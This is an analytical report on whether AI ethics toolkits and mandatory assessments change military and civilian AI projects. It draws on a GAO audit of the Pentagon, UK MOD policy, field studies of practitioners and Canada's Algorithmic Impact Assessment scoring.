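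The selection also affects which kinds of system the accounts cover. Athena's developers present it as a way to protect civilians, and ATRACT is meant to save wounded soldiers, so both are among the easiest military AI projects to defend in public. The campaign group Drone Wars has compiled a list of British programmes, and none of the five accounts covers any of them. The list includes Project Asgard, which aims to give the army AI-enabled strike weapons. Drone Wars' *Killing By Code* also reports that the UK Ministry of Defence refused to give details.

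Secrecy could also hide successes. A ministry might not disclose that it cancelled a weapon because the weapon couldn't tell soldiers from farmers, and a company is unlikely to announce that it narrowed its product after a bad assessment. None of the five accounts describes a cancelled project, but this is weak evidence about how often toolkits stop projects, because cancelled projects are probably the least likely to produce a paper.

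More cases exist inside government. In January 2024, according to MOD, the ministry was building a repository of case studies from AI teams across defence and planned to add lessons from ATRACT. The makers of a British ethics training tool for developers say in *Journey tree* that they hope to include real risk assessments with identifying details removed. Such examples would show other teams what a good assessment looks like, but they wouldn't fix the selection problem if officials picked only the best ones.

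A ministry could help show whether toolkits change defence systems by publishing yearly totals, without naming any weapons. The totals would cover how many projects completed an ethical risk assessment, how many changed a requirement or design as a result, how many were stopped because of the assessment, and how many mitigations the ministry later tested.

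## Do defence organisations use and enforce their toolkits?

A toolkit can change a design only if a project team uses it. American teams can ignore the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit without penalty, while in Britain every team that develops or uses AI must assess its ethical risks. The most detailed recent evidence on what teams do comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO spent two years auditing how the Department of Defense was putting its responsible AI guidance into practice.

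### Ten projects out of at least 378

Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026. They thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department's list of AI activities was also incomplete in 2022, when GAO found that it left out classified ones. Without a full list of AI projects, the department can't know what share of them used the toolkit.

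GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in the field, and four said they had not. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, points out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage. Still, recording a risk is only level 1, and it is hard to imagine a military system with no operational risks, so the four offices that had identified none probably hadn't looked yet.

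The department's Responsible AI tenets are six broad commitments from a 2021 memorandum on matters such as oversight and verification. Four officials said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets, which is a gap at level 2. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would.

The answers about governance were better. All ten components had taken at least one step, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to. Only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities, according to EconoTimes, so at least two of the nine had taken no steps towards those activities.

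According to EconoTimes, GAO warned that the ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. The officials were also describing their own projects to an auditor, which gave them a reason to describe them favourably.

These questions were about the tenets, so the answers don't show how many teams had filled in SHIELD, the toolkit's assessment. But two responses suggest why some teams would struggle with it. The Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A team can't type the details of a secret weapon into an unclassified form, so some of the projects that most need the toolkit may have little access to it. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms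 behind its suppliers' proprietary models. Even a conscientious team can't say whether such a model's training images included red crescents.

### Three people and a council without a charter

The Responsible AI Division in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is supposed to help teams with this work. The department authorised ten positions for it in 2023, including an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny reports that the department had filled three of them by February 2026, and that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

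The division has three people for 378 reported projects, or 126 projects each. It doesn't have to review them all because, according to GAO, the department leaves most of the implementation to its components. But NPR reports that officials in the survey told GAO that better access to people who knew the guidelines would help them.

Completing the forms would take fairly little staff time. The Defense Innovation Unit's older worksheets take a typical project 6 to 18 hours. At 18 hours each, all 378 projects would need about 6,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. Risky projects would take longer, but the Pentagon could easily spare the staff. Finding people who can tell a good answer from a bad one seems to be harder.

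Teams also temporarily lost their main forum for discussing how to put responsible AI into practice. The Responsible AI Working Council, which has brought the department's components together since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the work, and the Air Force struggled to learn how others were doing theirs, according to Bot Mutiny. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets.

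GAO ran its survey from 12 June to 14 August 2025, mostly or entirely within that gap, so the answers may be worse than in a normal year.

The department's progress on its overall plan has been slow too. In 2022 it divided the work of implementing responsible AI into 64 lines of effort, and by April 2026 it had finished 35 of them, or 54.7%. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's own targets: 56% by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 76% a year later and 84% by the end of September 2026. The department was thus still one line of effort short of its September 2024 target, and would have had to finish another 19 in about five months to meet the September 2026 one.

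Completing the plan might not make systems safer. According to Bureaucracy Times, the department counted finished tasks but had no measure of how well its projects were putting responsible AI into practice. The "50% complete" entry in the Australian risk matrix has the same weakness, but here it affects a whole department.

GAO recommended that the department define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both. NPR reports that it had made neither change by 22 October, but eight days is too short to prove much. The department's record on older advice is more worrying. In 2023, GAO recommended that it set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partially agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but had given no further information by September 2025, according to GAO. The auditors now suggest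 that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out their earlier recommendations on AI.

More staff and regular meetings would make the toolkit easier to use but would not oblige anyone to use it. Even the tenets behind it, which Czyz described to NPR as ultimately "a memo", are weaker than a formal department instruction.

### The January 2026 strategy

An AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026 has since changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). GAO conducted its survey before the memorandum, so the new strategy can't explain the survey's findings.

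Until then, responsible AI had meant designing, developing and using AI in a way that put the department's ethical principles into practice, as GAO describes it. In his section on the subject, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth says the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also says it must use models free of suppliers' usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

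Both demands are about which models the department buys. Neither requires a team to look for harms, write a requirement or test anything. Hegseth neither repeals nor mentions the ethical principles, but he orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memorandum. The toolkit's future depends partly on how that office interprets the order. He also says that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department. A cautious team might now hesitate to write "bias" in a risk register, even when the word describes a technical fault, such as a classifier that misses more red crescents than red crosses.

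The Department of War also gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. The language is meant to stop suppliers from forbidding military uses that the law allows. The department could still set stricter rules for itself. But many of the problems an ethics toolkit should catch are lawful, such as a screen layout that leads tired operators to approve every label. If suppliers can no longer object to such uses, the department's own review matters more.

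Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, which are rules set by the department's own policies rather than by an act of Congress. The "blockers" he wants to eliminate include obstacles in test and evaluation, certification, contracting and formal approval to operate a system.

### Why a voluntary toolkit is exposed

A programme in a hurry can skip the toolkit without a waiver from the board. The danger is that the board will waive the rules that give teams a reason to use it. For autonomous weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which is department policy. If the board exempted a project from the directive's requirement for plans on ethical principles, the team would lose its main reason to complete SHIELD.

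In August 2025 the department placed the Chief Digital and AI Office, which owns the toolkit, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO. The office had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The same under secretary now runs the Barrier Removal Board, so one official is responsible both for the office that promotes ethical assessment and for removing whatever slows AI down. That could settle disputes quickly, but a team that wants more time for an assessment has lost a route to the Deputy Secretary that did not go through the under secretary.

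The board's power to waive rules doesn't prove that it has waived any ethical ones. It can't waive a statute, so Congress could protect a minimum assessment by writing it into law. That would be safer than relying on the department's current intentions, which can change fast. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) said that the department would not, "at present", issue waivers from the risk practices then required for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. About a year later, the department had a board for waivers. The two policies cover different rules, but the department's attitude to waivers has clearly changed.

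The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the June memorandum on AI in national security as an order to adopt AI faster while ensuring that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". If the updated directive on autonomous weapons still requires teams to show how their projects follow ethical principles, SHIELD will remain useful to them.

### The department's case for speed

Hegseth claims that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He says commercial models improve so quickly that soldiers can't depend on ones that are months or years old, so he wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also wants small teams to compete, give their systems to operators, collect feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The Department of War concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks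 of imperfect alignment".

On this view, delay is itself dangerous. Hegseth says in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treats barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks". A year of approvals can lead to deaths if the finished system would have warned a convoy about an ambush. Fast trials can also reveal problems that a workshop misses. Engineers would probably learn more about mislabelled ambulances from a week of flying the surveillance drone through dust than from a month of discussion.

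GAO notes that under the department's older policy, the 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because soldiers hesitate to use systems they don't trust. For example, an operator who has seen the drone mislabel one ambulance may switch off its labels permanently.

Quick feedback misses some mistakes because operators never find out about them. Soldiers notice at once when the software freezes, but they may never learn that the "military truck" on the screen was an ambulance. Hegseth's memorandum orders measures of deployment speed, use and mission impact, and future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. A commander could count the protection of civilians as part of the mission, but the memorandum does not require it, so a widely used drone that mislabels ambulances could still score well.

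His complaint about testing is also hard to reconcile with a strategy based on learning quickly. An engineer can only confirm that a mitigation works by testing it, and each new model may need the test again. A department that updates its models every month therefore needs faster testing, and probably more of it. Some test procedures are surely slow for no good reason, and removing those would help.

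### Britain: compulsory, with the tools still arriving

The UK Ministry of Defence made ethical risk assessments compulsory in its directive JSP 936 before it had finished the tools for them. It had promised detailed guidance during 2024, and in the meantime it gave staff early versions of a risk framework, sets of assurance questions and a template for model cards. It planned to test and revise these on live projects. That is a sensible way to build a toolkit, but teams had to comply with a method that was still changing, and an auditor would have found it hard to say what counted as a proper assessment.

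Teams seem to have more help now. *The UK's AI Principles* directs them to a one-page question sheet for each of the five principles and to a library of earlier use cases. It suggests that teams with urgent projects borrow from similar work. This could save time when soldiers need equipment quickly, but it also makes it easy to copy an old answer that doesn't fit the new use, such as a desert assessment for a drone whose classifier must work in snow.

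At a May 2024 meeting of the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, participants warned that assessments "should not become a mere tick-box exercise", according to the MOD minutes. They reasoned that each ethical principle raises different risks in different operations, so teams have to judge trade-offs that no checklist can settle. They also wanted toolkits to influence the existing procurement process. This may be the more useful advice, because a buyer who writes an assessment's finding into a contract can refuse a drone that fails to meet it, a power that ethicists usually lack.

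The Ministry of Defence (MOD) describes the panel as an advisory body without decision-making authority. It has existed since 2021 and, according to the MOD, held its eleventh meeting in December 2025, an average of two or three meetings a year. That is often enough to comment on policy but not to follow individual projects.

British officials also feel pressure for speed. In May 2024 they asked the panel how to handle AI in urgent purchases for a war, and whether the process struck the right balance between pace and assurance. Participants thought it "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed. They suggested that if there was less time for testing, a system might have to be easier to explain, and good teamwork between people and machines would matter more. But an explanation helps an operator catch a mistake only if it reveals the mistake. A drone that mistook an ambulance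 for a truck could highlight exactly which pixels it relied on without revealing the error. The British approach at least tries to adapt the assessment to an emergency before anyone needs a waiver.

The rules are better documented than compliance with them. According to the Ministry of Defence (MOD), teams that had tried ethics workshops said in 2023 that they were a valuable prompt for discussion, though this is an opinion about usability. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the first to put the directive into practice in 2024, and the Army was preparing compliance statements. By October 2025, every major defence organisation had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, an article about the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

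These appointments matter because they make someone answerable for missing assessments. But they don't guarantee that assessments will be completed, or that completed assessments will change any designs. The Ministry of Defence (2025) describes the work as the start of a journey.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking a particular system. The UK Ministry of Defence declines to list systems that comply with the directive, saying that compliance depends on how a system does its job and can change with choices made at any point in its life. That is a fair reason not to approve whole types of weapon in advance, but a weaker reason not to publish whether a specific drone has a current assessment. The ministry has promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version is now due and would be a good opportunity to report how many teams have complied.

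### Australia's uncertain position

The Australian method had no official status at first, and it is unclear whether the defence department has since adopted it as policy. In 2022, Gaetjens and colleagues called their study of an imagined system the method's first formal application. If the department had made the method compulsory in 2020, real projects would almost certainly have formally applied it before that study.

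## What do practitioners do with toolkits, and where do findings stall?

Compliance figures can show whether a team filled in a form, but finding out what the team did next requires watching it work or asking about it later. Outsiders rarely get to do either on a defence project. The two most detailed accounts come from civilian organisations. For one, a researcher joined a technical team in a city government. For the other, researchers interviewed people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas, the worksheet that supplied risks for Athena AI's risk matrix.

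### A city team and its work list

Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do we do this?*, describe a major European city that had spent five years trying to put its manifesto on responsible data use into practice. They keep the city anonymous and use pseudonyms for its staff. The city hired ethics experts and designers, who built a toolkit to fit how its technical teams already worked. Teams had been using it for about a year when the fieldwork began in autumn 2023.

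The lead researcher spent five weeks with two teams, working as a designer on a route planner for people with impaired mobility, and joined meetings online before and after. The fieldwork covered 13 formal interviews, 30 team meetings and 15 other sessions. The published account follows only the team that had kept working with the toolkit, so it describes what happens when people are willing to use one.

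The toolkit centres on a workshop, held around a poster the size of a tablecloth:

1. The team states what the project is and whom it is for. Teams often get unexpected answers here, even when they have worked together for a long time.
2. It works through questions that connect the manifesto's values to the project.
3. It scores itself on each value and lists the risks that come with the low scores.
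4. It thinks of ways to reduce those risks, ranks them and writes a short brief, which it can cut off the poster and hang up by its desks.

The city's ethics experts also advise each team to choose one member to keep the process going. This team chose Nadine, a data scientist.

Nadine did not expect the brief to lead to action. The team planned its work every three weeks from a shared list of outstanding tasks, and she explained that anything of reasonable size had to be on that list, "otherwise it will not be considered to be picked up". She therefore rewrote the workshop's ideas as tasks. One was to give the route planner a second type of imagined user, with more complicated needs, to challenge the team's view of what counted as accessible. On her own initiative, she added that whoever took this task should work with a designer, because the decision would shape the project and she worried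 that somebody would forget to involve one. She considered making the research into this user a separate task but decided against it because things already moved so slowly.

This is how a finding gets from level 1 to level 2, and hardly any other study shows it in such detail. None of the four workshop steps produces a task, so turning ideas into tasks depended on Nadine, who had to judge how to word each idea, how big to make it and who should be involved. Her teammates said they appreciated this work. Rattay and colleagues don't report whether anyone finished the task about the second user, or whether the route planner changed because of it.

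### Moral stress

Nadine disliked being the team's "Ethics Owner", the researchers' name for her role. "It feels heavy," she said. Rattay and colleagues say that she and her coworkers experienced moral stress, a term from management research for the anxiety people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. Nurses have a similar experience when they know what a patient needs but lack the time or permission to provide it.

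The city team was frustrated and felt that the list of things they ought to be doing kept growing. Several suspected they were using the toolkit wrongly and asked the researcher how to use it correctly. Nadine felt the most strain because she was making moral judgements on everyone's behalf. Her colleagues eased the strain by reviewing one another's work and treating the ethics tasks like any others.

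The evidence that the toolkit caused this stress is weak. Nobody measured how the team felt before it had the toolkit, and people often ask a visiting expert what they are doing wrong. Other departments, excited about AI after ChatGPT's release, were also putting pressure on the team. But *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports similar "ethical fatigue" among people who work with AI, one of whom said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery".

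The way people cope with moral stress could affect design. Research on nurses has found that some start to avoid morally difficult situations and others leave the job. If engineers do the same, a toolkit that reveals problems well could eventually make a team less willing to look for them. Rattay and colleagues think this may explain why so many ethics efforts fail. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the team they watched had not given up. They also regard the discomfort as a sign that people have taken the questions seriously, so a toolkit that caused none would probably have little effect.

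Each entry in a risk register should still have an owner, because owning one task is a much smaller job than owning a team's ethics. A defence project could give the dust problem to one engineer and the red crescents to another, and have somebody else check that both get done.

### What the team could not decide

The team's concerns had very different fates, depending largely on who had the power to act on them.

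| Concern | What happened to it | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The route planner might serve too narrow a range of users. | Nadine put a task on the work list. | The team |
| The pilot version would not work for everybody. | The team lead proposed telling the public so. | The team |
| The city needed better pavements more than it needed an app. | The team kept the point in its records and noted an idea to share data on obstacles with officials. | Other departments and politicians |
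| A model for measuring pavements could also be used to punish people. | The team noticed after building the model, then made an extra effort to get the risk of misuse recognised. | Whoever used the model |
| It was unclear why the city should build its own version of ChatGPT. | The question kept coming up in workshops and planning meetings. | Senior managers |

The pavement model was originally meant to help wheelchair users. City planners know how wide a pavement is supposed to be, but not how much of it is clear of signs, trees and parked bicycles, so the team trained the model to measure the clear width. The team then realised that the model could also find badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots, which would make it easier to fine their owners but would not help wheelchair users. Paul, the team's AI specialist, remembered his reaction as "Oh, should we even do this?"

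The route planner raised an even harder problem, which no improvement to the software would fix. Nadine worried that a good app might take pressure off other departments to make the streets accessible. If so, the team could do everything on its work list and still leave wheelchair users worse off in the long run.

Johan, the project manager, said that some proposals might meet every regulation and still feel like a bad idea. The city's lawyers could stop a project that broke the rules, but the technical team could not stop a legal project that troubled it. In the end, he said, it would be "a sort of political choice" for a manager to sign off. It is partly right that the team could not veto policy, since voters did not elect the data scientists. But the team also had no reliable way to ask someone who could decide whether such a project should go ahead.

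### One page of questions

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, first published the Data Ethics Canvas in 2017. The single-page canvas has 15 bubbles of questions about data sources, the people affected, likely impacts and ways to reduce harm. The institute recorded 3,525 downloads in 2024. For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025) interviewed 22 users in early 2025, for 30 to 60 minutes each.

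Most interviewees were champions of the tool, meaning they had brought it into their organisation or led its ethics work. Seven worked for the institute, and two of the three researchers also had part-time jobs there, though neither had helped to design or roll out the Canvas. These connections helped the researchers find willing interviewees, but they probably also made the accounts more favourable.

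The users described several effects on projects:

| Reported effect | Interviewees cited |
|---|---|
| A project could go ahead because people saw ways to deal with their concerns | 5 |
| A consultant made recommendations | 3 |
| A project did not go ahead because it was too risky | 2 |
| The team kept a written list of challenges and referred to it when making decisions | 2 |
| The team added entries to a risk register | 1 |
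| Senior decision-makers received an assessment | 1 |

These are examples, not a survey, but more people credited the Canvas with helping a project go ahead than with stopping one. That could be good, since a nervous manager might have cancelled a useful project if nobody had worked out how to protect the data. It could also mean that an hour with a worksheet gave people unjustified confidence. The researchers did not ask for details of specific projects, because organisations are reluctant to share them, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

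The reports of the two stopped projects are the strongest claims in the study, because they would count as level 3. One of the two interviewees who made them also said that the Canvas helped when colleagues asked why the team was questioning things, because it could show that "we're not just making this stuff up". The other had used the Canvas to persuade senior staff to introduce compulsory ethics activities, with strict requirements to act on any concern. Two people are far too few to establish a pattern, but both had some backing beyond their own opinion.

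None of the interviewees described a formal evaluation of whether the Canvas had changed anything. People who ran workshops for other organisations often did not know whether anyone had acted on the results, or even whether the group had agreed on what to do. Several thought one to three hours was too short to produce useful actions. One complained that the Canvas identifies a possible harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". Champions have reason to remember their successes, so their doubts about follow-up are probably the most reliable part of the evidence.

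### Colleagues who ignore the form

Champions and willing teams are a small part of any organisation. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the rest in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" is short for responsible AI). During 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation and interviewed some of the staff. The organisation's governance team had written templates and training modules and coached people through them.

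The data scientists mostly ignored all this. One completed only the part of a design template about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team filled in its assessment templates after the fact, purely to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

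The study covers one organisation, and the researchers observed meetings rather than everyday programming, where people may have talked about harms in other words. Even so, it suggests that paperwork can mislead. A completed template from the team that worked backwards might look just like one from a team that had thought hard before it wrote any code, and the date on the form would be the main way to tell them apart.

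Nahar and colleagues then tried a different approach with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not champions. They used a language model to write short stories about harm from each participant's own system. In one example, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anybody uses it, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it. Participants who read surprising, specific stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

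The result fits the earlier finding about students and the Volkswagen scandal, but it also suggests that a story's familiarity matters. Nahar and colleagues believe the data scientists had heard the famous stories about biased algorithms so often that they no longer paid attention. A drone team might likewise learn more from an invented account of its own classifier missing an ambulance than from a well-known attack on a hospital. However, the gains were only in what the data scientists thought of and said during the study, away from their managers and deadlines.

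### Why findings stall

A team can act on a finding only if it controls whatever has to change. The city team could redefine its imagined user in an afternoon, but it couldn't widen a pavement or cancel a project that senior managers wanted. Similarly, the engineers on the surveillance drone could retrain the classifier on dusty images and perhaps argue for a better camera, but they usually couldn't decide to keep the aircraft out of towns or delay the programme six months to collect more data. A workshop that includes only engineers will therefore tend to produce technical fixes and a list of larger worries that nobody in the room can act on.

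Timing makes this worse. By the time the city team saw how somebody might misuse the pavement model, the model already worked. Building something narrower, which would have been the easiest remedy earlier, was now the hardest. A late finding often becomes a warning or a sentence in the documentation, since those are the only things people can still change easily.

Much of a modern system also comes from outside the team building it. Rattay and colleagues draw on David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who argue that building software from separate modules makes it hard to say who is accountable for what. Suppose one company trains the drone's vehicle classifier, a second builds the aircraft, a third combines them and a ministry decides where to fly. The first company doesn't know how anyone will use its labels, and the ministry doesn't know what was in the training images. Each could complete its own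 checklist and assume that someone else would deal with the ambulance. The city team faced the same problem as a supplier, because it wanted to be open about its models and might share them with organisations whose plans it could not control.

Worth and colleagues found a related gap between people who manage data and people who build AI with it. Several Canvas users had seen their jobs shift from data analysis to AI and were unsure how much of the new work the questions covered. One noted that the Canvas didn't address AI's environmental impact. If the data and AI teams each assume that the other's toolkit covers this, neither will record it.

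In their review of research on industry, Deng and colleagues found that it was often unclear, even within one organisation, who was responsible for documentation, and that people struggled to keep it up to date when models changed quickly. An outdated register can mislead readers, who may assume that the mitigations it lists still apply.

The final problem is that people rarely follow up after the workshop. An outside facilitator leaves, the team returns to its deadlines, and no one has promised to ask about the results three months later. Following up would take perhaps an hour, far less than the time ten people spend in an afternoon workshop. It seems to be neglected because it is nobody's job, and because the person who asks may learn that the workshop achieved nothing.

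### What toolkits leave out

Wong and colleagues found that the 27 toolkits in their sample largely treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff. Many also included instructions to consult the people a system might affect, but few offered guidance on how to find those people or what to do if they disagreed with the company.

The toolkits also relied on an optimistic account of how change happens, in which a developer reflects, the team talks and the design improves. One checklist was intended for developers "that have influence over how data science gets done", but the main difficulty is that developers may not have that influence. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO encourages any team member to raise a "Pause flag" if a feature doesn't feel right. This is a good idea if the project then pauses, but the cards would be much less useful to a junior engineer whose manager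 has already promised a delivery date.

Only one of the 27 toolkits had resources to help employees organise collectively. Wong and colleagues suggest that toolkits support joint action by workers and include exercises in which staff map who holds power over a decision. Joint action would not transfer easily to the armed forces, where the law often restricts it, but the mapping exercise would. A drone team could spend ten minutes of its workshop writing down who can delay the release, who controls the budget for test flights and who would have to sign for the remaining risk.

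The sample dates from 2021. Sixteen of its toolkits came from technology companies and only one from a government agency, so the criticism does not apply equally to every defence tool. The British directive, for example, says how senior an official must be to approve a given level of risk. But a newer, larger review suggests the general emphasis has not changed much. In *Decoding AI ethics*, Portegies, Hajri and colleagues (2025) analysed 87 ethical tools and found that most promote either a technological approach or one that combines technology with its social setting.

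In *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, Hollanek (2024) makes a deeper objection, arguing that most toolkits rest on a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits how much they can change. In his view, ethics can't be a box-ticking exercise for engineers or be separated from politics. A better form would not meet this objection. If the dispute is over whether an army should use software to help choose targets at all, a checklist about the software's accuracy presupposes that it should.

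He looks at alternatives inspired by feminist theory and critical design, and suggests ways to use the whole range of tools without overselling them. He does not conclude that people should abandon their toolkits, and Wong and colleagues also say that their critique is not a call to do so.

### The case for having one anyway

A drone team about to start work realistically chooses between a toolkit and no toolkit, though critics tend to compare toolkits with reforms they would prefer, such as more power for workers or a public debate about the technology. An engineer on that team may suspect that dust will confuse the classifier. Without some occasion to raise the concern, she may never mention it, because meetings don't set aside time for vague worries.

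A toolkit gives a practitioner a legitimate reason to speak up. Technology workers who helped design a fairness checklist had asked for this protection. One of the city's ethics experts designed the workshop to bring out doubts that had no place in any other meeting. A toolkit also gives people with different jobs some shared terms. A Canvas user described technical colleagues who had cared only about data and building tools, but came to see ethical questions as something to consider in their analysis.

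The third benefit is a written record of the engineer's concern. Her manager can still overrule her, but he can't later claim that nobody mentioned it, and he may prefer a fortnight of extra test flights to having his name next to that decision. On this view, being procedural is no more a fault in a toolkit than in a pilot's checklist, and it gives a junior employee some leverage over a senior one.

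Some evidence suggests that tools can make people feel more able to act. In *Practitioner Trajectories of Engagement with Ethics-Focused Method Creation*, Gray, Obi and colleagues (2023) ran three-hour workshops in which 26 people, half of them students with some professional experience, assembled their own ethics plans from pieces of existing methods. Most realized they could make changes at work in ways they had not fully appreciated. But people are often most hopeful at the end of a good workshop, and this finding doesn't show that they went on to make any changes.

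The field evidence supports the first two benefits fairly well. People in both main studies said the tools had helped them raise doubts and discuss them, and they are well placed to judge this. The evidence also counts against the strongest reading of Hollanek's argument. The city's toolkit was highly procedural, with scores, a diagram and a brief to cut out, yet its users still asked the political question of why the city was building these systems at all. They got stuck afterwards, when they needed an answer from somebody else.

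Reduction even helped in one respect. Nadine turned a discussion about what accessibility means into a task that a colleague could finish in three weeks. Something was surely lost, but the ideas that nobody reduced in this way stayed on the wall. Hollanek's argument is much stronger for concerns that don't fit on a work list. A team that measures its ethics by completed tasks could finish "define a second user" and forget about making the city's streets fair to disabled people, which isn't a task.

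The third benefit is the weakest in practice. A manager has to respond to a written concern only if a rule or custom requires it. The city team's documents were full of concerns that had gone no further, and the team that completed its templates for clients shows how easily people can write a record to suit its reader.

### When a finding became work

The clearest cases of a finding turning into work had a few things in common. The city team's second user became a task because a respected member wrote it into the system the team already used to decide what everyone did next. The task was small enough to finish and within the team's power, and the team trusted one another enough to say when something was unfinished. A concern beyond the team's power needed a senior person who was obliged to deal with it, as in the organisation whose staff had to act on anything the ethics activities found.

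Two of the Canvas users had built their own versions of the process with compulsory follow-up. In one, a product manager checks how people have thought through the questions. This modest change addresses the complaint that nobody knows what happened after the workshop. Worth and colleagues conclude that building ethics assessment into required procedures offers more hope of lasting practice. One interviewee had noticed that public bodies and charities were keener on the Canvas but less likely to make it part of how they worked than private companies that became keen. This is only one person's impression, but defence ministries are public bodies too, and their enthusiasm at a workshop may be a poor guide to what they do afterwards.

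Incentives probably matter too. Deng and colleagues report that good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets, which has kept them working on it even though it takes a lot of effort. Such targets will mainly produce documentation, so a ministry that wanted better drones could reward teams for the share of recorded risks they had tested, which would be harder to achieve through paperwork alone.

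For the drone team, all this suggests a rule for the last half hour of a workshop. Before people leave, the team puts whatever it can fix on its normal work list, with a name and a date, and sends the rest to a named manager, who has to reply in writing by an agreed day, even if the reply is no. Neither step needs a new toolkit, and the second would give the engineers an answer to the kind of questions that stayed open for the city team.

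Requiring the work would not be enough on its own. In regulated fields such as finance, healthcare and recruitment, Deng and colleagues found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise, and the testing stayed improvised.

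## Do mandatory government assessments change what gets built?

Governments can make teams complete an assessment, but making them answer it well is harder. Outsiders can check the quality of the answers more easily in civilian agencies than in defence ministries. The British defence directive is compulsory, for example, but outsiders rarely see what teams write under it. Canadian departments have to publish their civilian assessments, and some Dutch agencies have let researchers read theirs.

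### Canada: a score that sets the duties

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before deploying an automated decision system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies this rule to software that makes or supports a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A program that only sorts benefit claims for an official could therefore require an assessment.

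The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government, runs the assessment as an online questionnaire. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
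| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. Teams earn mitigation points for measures such as audit trails, data quality checks and a way to appeal. A team with at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80%) deducts 15% from its raw score, and a team with fewer deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level.

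| Level | Score | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Compulsory, with stricter requirements |

The level also affects how much people must be involved in decisions. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, a level I or II system could decide without a person's direct involvement, but at levels III and IV a person had to make the final decision. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers before development, test the system, monitor its results, and give people a way to challenge a decision.

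Suppose a department is building software to decide applications for a disability benefit. The team answers "no" to a mitigation question worth one point, then changes its answer to "yes".

| | First answers | After one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 92 | 92 |
| Mitigation score | 61 of 77 (79.2%) | 62 of 77 (80.5%) |
| Deduction | None | 13.8 (15% of 92) |
| Final score | 92 (54.4%) | 78.2 (46.3%) |
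| Level | III | II |

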